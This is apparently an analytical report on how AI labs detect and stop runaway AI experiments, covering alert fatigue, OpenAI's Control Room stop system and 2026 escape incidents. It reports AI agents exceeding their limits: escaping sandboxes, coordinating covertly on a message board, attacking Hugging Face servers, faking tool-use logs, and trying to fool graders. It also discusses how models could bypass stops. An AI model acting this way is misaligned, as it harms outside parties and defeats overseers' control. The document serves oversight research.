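Outside auto mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

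The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits alarm fatigue, but the testers may also have learned, correctly, that almost every prompt was harmless. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because even early in a session about five testers in six approved the dangerous command.

Human review also added almost nothing to the classifier. The testers caught only six commands that it had missed, which would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 of the 1,053.

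Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own code was at risk. A responder woken at night by a severe alert would probably look harder than someone clicking through prompts. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. But the experiment gives strong reason not to assume that people will notice danger just because it appears on their screen.

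Data from ordinary use suggest that how often people object depends on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans come up less often and give users more to judge, and users may also have more opinions about them. Many users also respond to constant prompts by getting rid of them. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned permission checks off or told the system to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions to the computer itself. In an experiment, this would be like going from overriding alerts one at a time to bypassing the safeguard.

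Users who approve an agent's actions automatically can still be paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code give it full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes that increase as small. These users may be intervening occasionally instead of approving every step, which could be a better use of their attention.

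### Trusting a machine that is wrong

People also make the opposite mistake of following a machine when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this automation bias. It also discusses anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research, and it does not estimate the size of either effect in people who supervise agents.

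Automation bias can lead a responder to make two kinds of mistake. If the responder obeys a false alert from the monitor, the company loses the cost of a halt, which is $200,000 in the example. If the responder accepts an investigating AI agent's wrong conclusion that the activity was harmless, the company risks losing the $50 million. So a responder should be more suspicious when a machine reports that activity is harmless than when it raises an alert, at least when the possible losses are this unequal.

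*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people handle false reassurance. In the study, 36 people who could program in Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it contained a visible error that made the automatic checks fail. In the rest, it contained a hidden error, and the checks passed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

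The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. When they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. A responder's confidence is therefore poor evidence that an alert is false. Time spent was a better guide, since participants spent almost 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and about 6 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests choosing responders for their understanding of the system under test rather than their experience with agents.

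A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and across the whole study participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern is real, a frightening incident may do little to improve how carefully people check two days later.

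### Reducing the number of alerts

The simplest remedy is to send people fewer alerts. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested this in a simulation of 125 actions by an AI agent. In one version, the simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then got steadily worse. When the reviewer had to judge every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the system sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, including some that were never reviewed. No human took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so the simulation can't show how many alerts real responders can handle.

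Too many alerts could also help an attacker. In the simulation, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval under a system that sent most routine actions for review, and no chance under one that sent about a quarter of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers out this way.

Deciding which alerts to drop is difficult. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with the types that doctors mostly override for good reason, such as drug allergy warnings. In the two Saudi hospitals, however, allergy warnings were among the alerts that staff most often overrode wrongly, so an organisation apparently has to find out for itself which of its alerts are worthless.

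A type of alert may be worth keeping in an AI experiment even if few of its alerts are true. Under the stakes in the example, halting is still worth it when one alert in 100 is real, because the threshold is one in 200. If responders can't keep up, making each alert easier to handle is safer than ignoring them. Auto mode does this by blocking a suspicious command and letting the agent try something else, so a human sees only repeated cases.

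### Severity and evidence

Grading alerts by severity lets a company focus on those where a mistake would do the most harm. OpenAI reserves its highest priority for a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Poly and colleagues likewise recommend ranking drug warnings by the harm they could prevent, and note that warnings a doctor cannot easily dismiss may reduce inappropriate overrides if hospitals use them sparingly. A grade should reflect *p*, *r* and *H* together. An unlikely disaster that a prompt halt would prevent may deserve a page at night more than a near-certain nuisance or a disaster that has already happened.

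Results so far from showing evidence with the alert are disappointing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. The final display set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

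The kind of evidence people see may make a difference. In an earlier round, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a display built around the requirements of the task. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Anthropic's classifier similarly did worse on a test of dangerous actions when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its commands. Anthropic now withholds both, partly so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. By the same reasoning, an alert about the sandbox should probably begin with the connection, the list of permitted targets and the rule that the model may have broken. The model's explanation and the investigating agent's verdict could come after the responder has formed a view.

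Mitchell and colleagues propose adding deliberate points of friction, training people to recognise fatigue, and rotating the people on duty. Rotation would help with fatigue, but judging by Anthropic's testers, people who have just started also miss most of the danger.

### Auditing the alerts that people dismiss

A company can't know whether its responders are ignoring false alarms or real ones unless it later reviews the alerts they dismissed. Such a review is part of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, which looks at many cases together to change the system, while real-time oversight deals with the case at hand. The review needs a recorded reason for each dismissal, and in the Saudi hospitals that reason was missing for more than a third of the alerts.

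*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* sampled 300 overrides of warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, 200 from the doctors who overrode most often and 100 from the rest. One researcher checked each override against the patient's record and written criteria, a physician then reviewed the case, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The reviewers did not know how often any individual doctor overrode warnings. An AI company could review overrides by its directors and responders in the same way, using reviewers from outside the project.

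The audit would need to be larger for alerts about very serious dangers. If reviewers check 300 dismissed alerts at random and find that all were false, the true share of real alerts among the dismissals could still be about 1%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. That is twice the 0.5% threshold in the example. Reviewers would need to check about 600 without finding a real one to be reasonably confident that the share was below the threshold.

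Responders can also learn from audits. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Practice may explain part of the gain, and their confidence fell only slightly. A company with too few real alerts to learn from could plant some, as Anthropic did with its testers, and tell the responders afterwards which ones they missed.

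## What stops the experiment, and what happens if nobody decides

Weeks after an experiment has ended, an audit may find that an alert was wrongly dismissed. While the experiment is still running, the responder may study the network log for an hour without being able to tell whether the breach is real, or may sleep through the page. The company's default rule then determines whether the experiment continues. There are four main options for this rule.

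| Default rule | If nobody acts | Error it favours | What the responder has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue until someone orders a stop | The experiment continues | Letting a real breach run on | Make the case for a halt and order it |
| Stop unless someone shows by a deadline that the alert is false | The experiment stops at the deadline | Halting for a false alarm | Disprove the alert in time |
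| Stop if nobody answers the page | The experiment stops after a short wait | Halting for a false alarm while staff are away | Answer the page |
| Stop at once without asking | The experiment has already stopped | Halting for a false alarm | Decide whether to restart |

If the experiment continues until someone orders a stop, anyone who wants a halt has to argue for it against the director, possibly at two in the morning and with very little evidence. This default suits alerts about minor problems, where a halt would usually do more harm than it prevented.

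A deadline reverses that position, because the experiment now halts if the doubt isn't resolved in time. It also gives the director a reason to help, since he loses his run if nobody can explain the connection, and he probably knows which machines are practice targets. But the experiment continues until the deadline, and people may call an alert false just to meet it.

A rule that stops the experiment when nobody answers has no further effect once somebody acknowledges the page, even if that person misunderstands the alert or goes back to bed. It would not have stopped the OpenAI training run that escaped in September, which continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

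An immediate stop lets the responder investigate while the model is idle. OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions works this way. Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on how much harm the model could do during the investigation and how much the pause costs. In the earlier example, the alert has an 8% chance of being real, the possible harm is $50 million, and each hour of pause costs $10,000. If the harm builds up evenly over ten hours, a real breach does $2.5 million of harm every half hour. Letting the experiment run for another half hour therefore adds $200,000 of harm on average, while pausing it costs $5,000. On these figures, pausing first is cheaper whenever the chance of a real breach is above 0.2%.

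The result depends heavily on whether the experiment can resume where it left off. If every stop destroys a night's work worth $200,000, stopping at once costs about as much as waiting half an hour. Making experiments easy to pause and resume would therefore make automatic stops much more acceptable.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under a rule it adopted in August 2026, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause an activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive".

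The burden of proof is on those who want to continue the experiment. A responder who is still unsure after half an hour whether the breach is real has enough reason to pause. According to the technical report on the July incident, responders who receive a page can end the experiment, not just recommend a halt.

If "conclusively" is taken literally, very little evidence could meet the standard in 30 minutes. A workable interpretation is that the chance of a real breach must fall below the level at which halting is worthwhile, which was 0.5% in the earlier example. The odds of a breach in that example began at 9 to 100, so the responder would need evidence about 18 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real breach to get below 0.5%. A record showing that the mysterious machine was a permitted target and that no other unexplained traffic left the sandbox might be enough, but the director's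 assurance that everything is fine would not be.

In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published eight days after the rule, the 30 minutes start when the responders are paged. They therefore get the full half hour even if the alert took a long time to reach them. Because evaluation alerts page staff only in working hours, an alert from the hacking test at 2 a.m. would not start the clock until morning.

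"Expected" is also weaker than "required". If OpenAI required a pause, a team that continued past the deadline would break the procedure even if the alert later turned out to be false. Because a pause is only expected, it is less clear whether that team would have to explain itself. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) uses stronger wording, reporting that the procedures "call for them to immediately pause", but OpenAI used "expected" on 18 August and in both documents it published on 26 August.

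The weaker word may be justified, since a rigid requirement could force a halt when halting is dangerous. But the expectation applies to three teams, and each could reasonably assume that another will act. OpenAI said in August that it still had to clarify who has the authority to pause and restart work.

### Stopping without a person

According to its technical report, OpenAI was building a system that would automatically terminate evaluations if the people it had paged did not respond "within a short period of time". OpenAI did not specify how long that period was, and the plan did not mention training runs. In the accompanying post, OpenAI set a more ambitious goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

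Some critical alerts at OpenAI can already pause work, as NDTV Profit reported, and Control Room accepts termination orders directly from the monitoring system. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, the monitoring system may stop a job depending on the details and severity of the problem.

It is less clear what happened to the plan for unanswered pages. The Indian Express and Raj both describe Control Room in some detail, but neither mentions a timer that stops a job when nobody responds. OpenAI may have built one, or it may have decided that automatic stops for severe alerts make one unnecessary. In that case, less severe alerts would still depend on a person who may be asleep.

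A company with a system like Control Room could easily combine the deadline with an automatic stop. The system would terminate the job 30 minutes after the alert unless a named responder had recorded evidence that the alert was false. Whether teams were expected or required to pause would then make no difference, because someone would have to act deliberately, and leave a record, to keep the job running.

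### How Control Room stops a job

Control Room connects the code for a research job, the inference engines that run the models, and a central service that tracks which jobs may continue.

1. Before a job starts, its code requests a job ID from Control Room (agent work also needs its approved safety case).
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, its code sends the request and the job ID to an inference engine. One job may use several models and engines.
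3. The engine passes the ID to Control Room and asks for permission before producing anything.
4. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination order with the job's ID, and Control Room records the job as terminated.
5. Control Room then denies permission for any request with that ID, and every engine refuses to produce output for it.

The last step can take up to 35 seconds to work. OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, a store of recent answers. Its research jobs make so many requests that the engines apparently reuse a recent permission briefly instead of waiting for a new one. A job that received permission just before the termination order can therefore continue until that permission expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The 35 seconds is OpenAI's own figure, and CIOL notes that the company has published no independent test of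 how the system performs under different conditions.

Raj reports that OpenAI decided against putting the stop in the code for each research job because many different teams write that code and change it often. Every team would have had to include the stop and keep it working, and a single careless edit could have removed it. The inference engines have far fewer and more uniform code paths, so OpenAI can put the check in one place and apply it to every request.

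This also makes the stop harder to bypass. A director who controls the code for his own experiment could delete a stop from it, but he can't produce model output without going through an engine. The model under test may also be able to reach the experiment's code. In July, OpenAI's models sometimes tried to hide their cheating by injecting malicious code into the container (an isolated computing environment) that evaluated their work. The models could have reached a stopping program in that container.

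But a job ID identifies only one job, and the July incident involved several evaluation runs whose agents shared stolen credentials. Stopping one run would have left the others with everything it had found. In August OpenAI was developing tools to halt all work of one type, all work by one kind of agent, or every run of one evaluation. These tools would deal with the problem if they work alongside Control Room.

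The July response shows that finding and stopping everything by hand can be slow. On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, from running. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the responsible model family. On 29 July they found and shut down another version from the same family. A central register of running jobs should make that search much quicker.

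Staff would still have to clean up after the models were cut off. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and shut down six groups of containers they had started. The models had also put a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, and cutting off the models would not have removed it.

### Adding up the delays

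The table below adds Control Room's 35 seconds to the time that detection, paging and the decision take, in three cases. In "OpenAI's targets", each step takes the longest time OpenAI aims to allow, including the 30-minute interval between checks that it is working towards for frontier training and internal coding. "September timings" is based on Business Today's report that the monitor flagged that month's escape within 15 minutes, and on the assumption that the page went out immediately and the responders used their full half hour. The last column leaves out the human decision.

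| Step | OpenAI's targets | September timings | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape to flag | 30 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Flag to page | 30 min | 0 min | – |
| Page to decision | 30 min | 30 min | – |
| Order to end of output | 35 sec | 35 sec | 35 sec |
| **Total** | **About 91 min** | **About 46 min** | **About 16 min** |

Control Room accounts for only about 1% of the total in the September column. Eliminating its 35-second delay would make very little difference, while stopping the job before the investigation would save half an hour. The most serious delays may not appear in the table. If an evaluation escapes at 2 a.m. and staff first see the alert at 9 a.m., the job could run for seven and a half hours even if they follow the 30-minute rule.

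### What agents could do in that time

The July intrusion gives a rough idea of how much agents can do before a stop takes effect. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. If the actions were spread evenly over those three days, the agents took about 240 an hour, or four a minute.

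At that rate, agents could take about 370 actions in 91 minutes, 190 in 46 minutes and 60 in 16 minutes. They could take two or three in Control Room's 35 seconds, and about 1,800 before staff stopped an evaluation that had escaped at 2 a.m. If the activity lasted two days instead of three, these numbers would be 50% higher.

The true rate may have been higher, since Dubach's figure includes only the actions that investigators recovered. Activity also probably came in bursts, which an average doesn't show. The number of actions is a poor measure of harm, because one action might list the files in a folder while another takes control of a server.

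OpenAI's timeline shows how quickly the harm can grow. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Hugging Face server first gave an agent confidential information about its configuration. By 05:04, working credentials for Hugging Face's systems were on a message board that agents in other evaluations could read. This took 26 minutes, which is less time than OpenAI gives its responders to decide.

The agents needed much longer to do the worst of the damage. They first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server that afternoon, and took almost 13 more hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of servers. If the first alert had come at 04:38, a halt half an hour later would have been too late to keep the credentials private, but it could still have prevented most of what followed. The 30-minute rule is riskiest when the monitor detects an attack late. OpenAI's replay suggests that its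 current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day earlier, in which case half an hour would have mattered very little.

### The cost of failing closed

Control Room is fail-closed, meaning that the engines deny every request while it is down. An attacker, a model or an impatient employee therefore can't keep a job running by disabling the system that would stop it. The drawback is that a fault in Control Room can stop research across the company even if there is nothing wrong with any experiment.

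Even if Control Room worked 99.9% of the time (an invented figure), OpenAI's research would stop for almost nine hours a year. Raj explains that OpenAI runs its public models on separate infrastructure with its own means of taking a model down, so customers would probably not notice.

Earlier outages at OpenAI show that a central control system can cause unexpected trouble. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change to a system that mostly managed low-priority work but also managed some of the models customers were using. The error rate for ChatGPT's search feature rose sharply for about 35 minutes, and one model performed poorly for about 20.

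Ending a protective stop can also cause an outage. In another incident, a circuit breaker (software that pauses an operation to protect the rest of a system) had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models, while other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and removed several inference engines from service. OpenAI needed about 30 minutes to restore normal service. After a Control Room outage, many waiting jobs could similarly request output all at once, so it may be safer to resume them gradually.

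The cache probably protects research from very short outages, because an engine with a recent permission can continue for a few seconds without a new one. If OpenAI removes that delay to end jobs instantly, every request will depend on Control Room working at that moment. A company that wants both instant stops and few interruptions would need a very reliable central service, probably with several copies ready to take over from each other.

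The amount of work lost in an outage depends on the job. A training run that regularly saves its progress loses only what it has done since the last save. An agent halfway through a long task may lose more, because its connections can time out and leave files or systems half changed.

Broad stops also interrupt safety work. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output for any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each type of work before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of training runs and evaluations involving Astra were still on hold. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first, which suggests that the stop had delayed some of that work too. A Control Room outage could also stop the AI models that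 investigate alerts, if they run on the same engines.

After a few outages, staff will probably ask for exceptions. A team with a deadline may want its own job exempted, or may want the engines to grant permission whenever Control Room fails to answer. The second exception would be particularly dangerous, because anyone able to cause an outage, including a capable model, could then keep a job running. If exceptions are unavoidable, a company should settle them in advance, based on what each job can do. A job that only sorts text and has no tools is a reasonable candidate, but a hacking test is not, even if the director needs the result urgently.

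## Two alerts at OpenAI in 2026

Twice in 2026, an OpenAI monitor correctly flagged agents breaking out of their limits, but the experiment continued. In June, staff traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. In September, a reviewer acknowledged an alert within minutes, but the training run continued for another two and a half hours.

### What staff knew before the break-in

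In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents in these runs had no internet access, and some had tasks that they couldn't complete without it. They could reach Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's servers that supplied software packages. On 12 May, one agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make the service fetch material from the internet for them.

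On the same day, agents in an unrelated experiment found six Hugging Face access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, but it means agents were using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the break-in.

Around this time, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom the team told. Whoever was in charge of the training could presumably have stopped it, but it is unknown whether that person heard about the problem.

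On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for ways to connect to them, inside OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to a run of the hacking test ExploitGym, in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

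OpenAI's account describes an alert but mentions no advice from the tool to halt, no standing rule that such an alert meant stop, and no director who insisted on continuing. On this evidence, there was no halt recommendation for a director to overrule. The staff knew the alert was real, since they had confirmed the activity and found something more worrying behind it. In the terms of the earlier formula, *p* was close to 1, so they must have thought that the possible harm was small or that a halt would prevent little of it. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. It also doesn't say whom they advised, so outsiders can't tell who had the right to decide or whether that person ever considered a halt.

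The advice is partly understandable, because agents in a hacking test are likely to probe machines. The message board was harder to explain, since the agents were supposed to work separately. The responders also seem to have missed the most serious problem, which was that the previous evening agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. OpenAI says it found evidence of this only on 5 July.

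By 29 June, the agents could run their own code on the Artifactory server, and late on 4 July the volume of their activity knocked it out of service. A second alert followed the next day, and this time responders recognised that agents had taken over the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. OpenAI also paused a number of evaluations, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee.

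In July, people with the power to stop experiments stopped some, but they lacked information that others in the company had. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, though responders had seen it on 27 June and an internal team had seen it in May. The leaders treated the incident as a compromised server that needed repair, which was reasonable given what they knew. The repair did not address the agents' tendency to cooperate and get around restrictions. Rebuilding the server also erased the live message board, the most visible sign of that tendency, although OpenAI kept a copy of the old server's storage.

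OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues name the person who approved it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The new ExploitGym experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. The first ones in the records Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Three hours later, agents had again reached the public internet through a weakness in Artifactory that the repairs had not fixed. By the following afternoon, they had begun building a new message board.

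About 1,200 agents eventually used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

The agents also didn't need the attack to cheat. Success in ExploitGym means retrieving a secret string from the target program, and the agents soon worked out how to generate these strings without attacking the target. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the string. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not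 check this, so the agents could have submitted the strings they had generated.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One paused because it thought it should not harm a real outside system. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The paused agent treated the message as authorisation and continued, although neither agent had authority over the experiment.

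Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. No misalignment monitor covered these evaluations, and OpenAI reports no security alert between 5 and 19 July, so staff who could have stopped the runs had no apparent reason to.

Many of the agents did stop, all at once, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including all eleven that an AI analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents still copied source code on 13 July, before Hugging Face locked them out. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was, and OpenAI's timeline doesn't include the event. If it was a routine technical process, it limited the attack more than any decision by OpenAI's staff did.

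Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced after the break-in, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

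### What a halt in June could have prevented

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the accompanying post, it wrote that they "should have" and acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. By writing "should have", OpenAI admitted a mistake, but neither phrase means that an earlier response would have prevented the break-in.

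A halt on 27 June would have ended the run that was attacking OpenAI's own systems. It would probably have prevented the outage and might have led responders to the administrator accounts a week sooner.

A halt alone would probably not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI paused evaluations in early July, repaired the server and removed the old credentials. Within a day of the restart, new agents in new runs had reached the internet through a different weakness. If OpenAI had halted the run on 27 June, made the same repairs and restarted two days later, the break-in might have happened a week earlier.

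To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would have had to use the halt to investigate why isolated agents were communicating and what else they could reach. It might then have removed Artifactory from the test environment, as it did after 20 July. That would have closed the route that agents used in July, though they might have found another. OpenAI might also have extended its misalignment monitors to hacking tests. Its later replay suggests that its improved monitors would have given more than a day's warning, but it is unclear how well its June monitors would have done.

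Late May was probably a better time to intervene than late June. The model behind most of the break-in had trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, and it believes that training reinforced the behaviour. The model was taking the ExploitGym test by 26 June, so stopping the test on 27 June would not have removed anything it had learned. Stopping the training in late May and correcting the faulty tasks might have prevented some of that learning.

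The June advice still looks wrong, even judged only on what the responders knew. They had found agents getting around the isolation that was supposed to make a hacking test safe, and a pause of a few hours would have done little harm. Continuing could have been a mistake even if stopping would not have prevented the disaster that followed at Hugging Face.

### What remains unexamined

In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings, a blunter summary of the technical report than OpenAI's own. No outsider has published an examination of why the company failed to act.

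The investigation by Wijk and colleagues could not fill that gap. OpenAI set the investigation's period as 26 June to 13 July, which included the June alert, but the investigators saw only one agent transcript from before the rebuild on 6 July. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from the intervening days. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour, but not how well the safeguards had worked or how OpenAI had handled its own investigation. The agreement also did not include checking OpenAI's technical report.

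The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although some agents in the attack ran on the same model. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. They acknowledge that this affected some of their choices in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

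OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with what Wijk and colleagues found. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied, agents had faked some of these records. A transcript could show one command while the agent's computer ran another. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible. OpenAI's monitors may use records that the agents did not affect. If the monitors use transcripts like these, a responder who sees only the transcript could wrongly conclude that an alert was false.

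The biggest gaps in OpenAI's account are what happened to the internal team's observation in May and what the people who approved the July restart knew about the June alert. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the main cause was poor judgement, unclear authority or a message that never reached the right person. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

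### The September run that did not stop

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was looking for information about a person, using biographical details and clues in a public blog post. It was supposed to have access only to stored copies of web pages. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), its search tool returned irrelevant results, and its first attempts to reach other search engines failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the agent sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, including "What is the capital of France".

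TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the timings from OpenAI's incident report. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically at that point, but it continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the two and a half hours began with the acknowledgement, the agent could have had internet access for up to about 2 hours 48 minutes. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) notes that the failure became public while US lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches.

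TechSpot calls this a failed kill switch in its headline. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and it didn't, but press accounts of the incident report don't identify the cause. The mechanism may have broken down, it may never have been connected to this run, or acknowledging the alert may have cancelled the stop.

It is also unclear why nobody stopped the run by hand sooner. If this alert was among the most severe, the run should have been paused under the 30-minute rule about two hours before it ended. The reviewer may have assumed that the system had already stopped it. In that case, the automatic stop was worse than having none, because it failed after giving the reviewer a reason not to act. A simple precaution would be to show on every alert whether the job is still producing output, and to page someone again if it is.

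OpenAI's safety case relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second was correct. But detection can't contain an agent unless someone or something then stops it. A safety case that relies on a monitor should therefore also state how soon the run will stop after an alert, and include evidence from a test of the whole sequence.

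OpenAI ended the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and use in which its most capable models had access to tools. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, five days after the escape. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and done more adversarial testing. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the scoring had correctly penalised the escape, and planned to start a new run with better alignment training.

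Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI made after the July incident were insufficient. In a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, said the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick patch. The July restart supports her concern, because OpenAI had closed one route but left another open.

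### Faster alerts, slower stops

The table below compares the June alert, the July alert that finally led OpenAI to stop its hacking tests, and the September alert.

| | 27 June | 19 July | 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from internet access to alert | 32 days after the first known case | 11½ days after the restarted tests got out | Up to 15 minutes |
| Human response | Staff advised that a stop was not required | Responders investigated and linked the alert to ExploitGym | A reviewer acknowledged the alert in 3 minutes |
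| Time from alert to stop | No stop followed the alert | Over 5½ hours until stopping began | About 2½ hours |

Between July and September, the time to an alert fell from 11½ days to 15 minutes, while the time from alert to stop only halved. These are two incidents of different kinds, so the figures don't measure OpenAI's general performance. The September delay is harder to excuse because the alert concerned a known training run, whereas in July responders had to trace unusual account activity back to an experiment.

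The obstacles to stopping were also different. In June, responders understood much of what the agents were doing but advised against a stop, and the leaders who handled the next incident didn't learn what the responders knew. A faster stopping mechanism would not have helped, because nobody ordered a stop. In September, the decision to stop seems to have been easier. OpenAI had stated in August that paged responders could end an experiment, although it is unclear whether the reviewer who acknowledged the alert had that power. The delay came after the acknowledgement, when the automatic stop failed and nobody promptly stopped the experiment manually.

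The September delay apparently did little harm, because the agent used its access to put simple questions to a chatbot. In July, agents needed only 26 minutes to extract Hugging Face's credentials and share them with other agents. With agents like those, a delay of two and a half hours could have been very harmful.

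## Interlocks and warnings overridden in medicine, nuclear power and spaceflight

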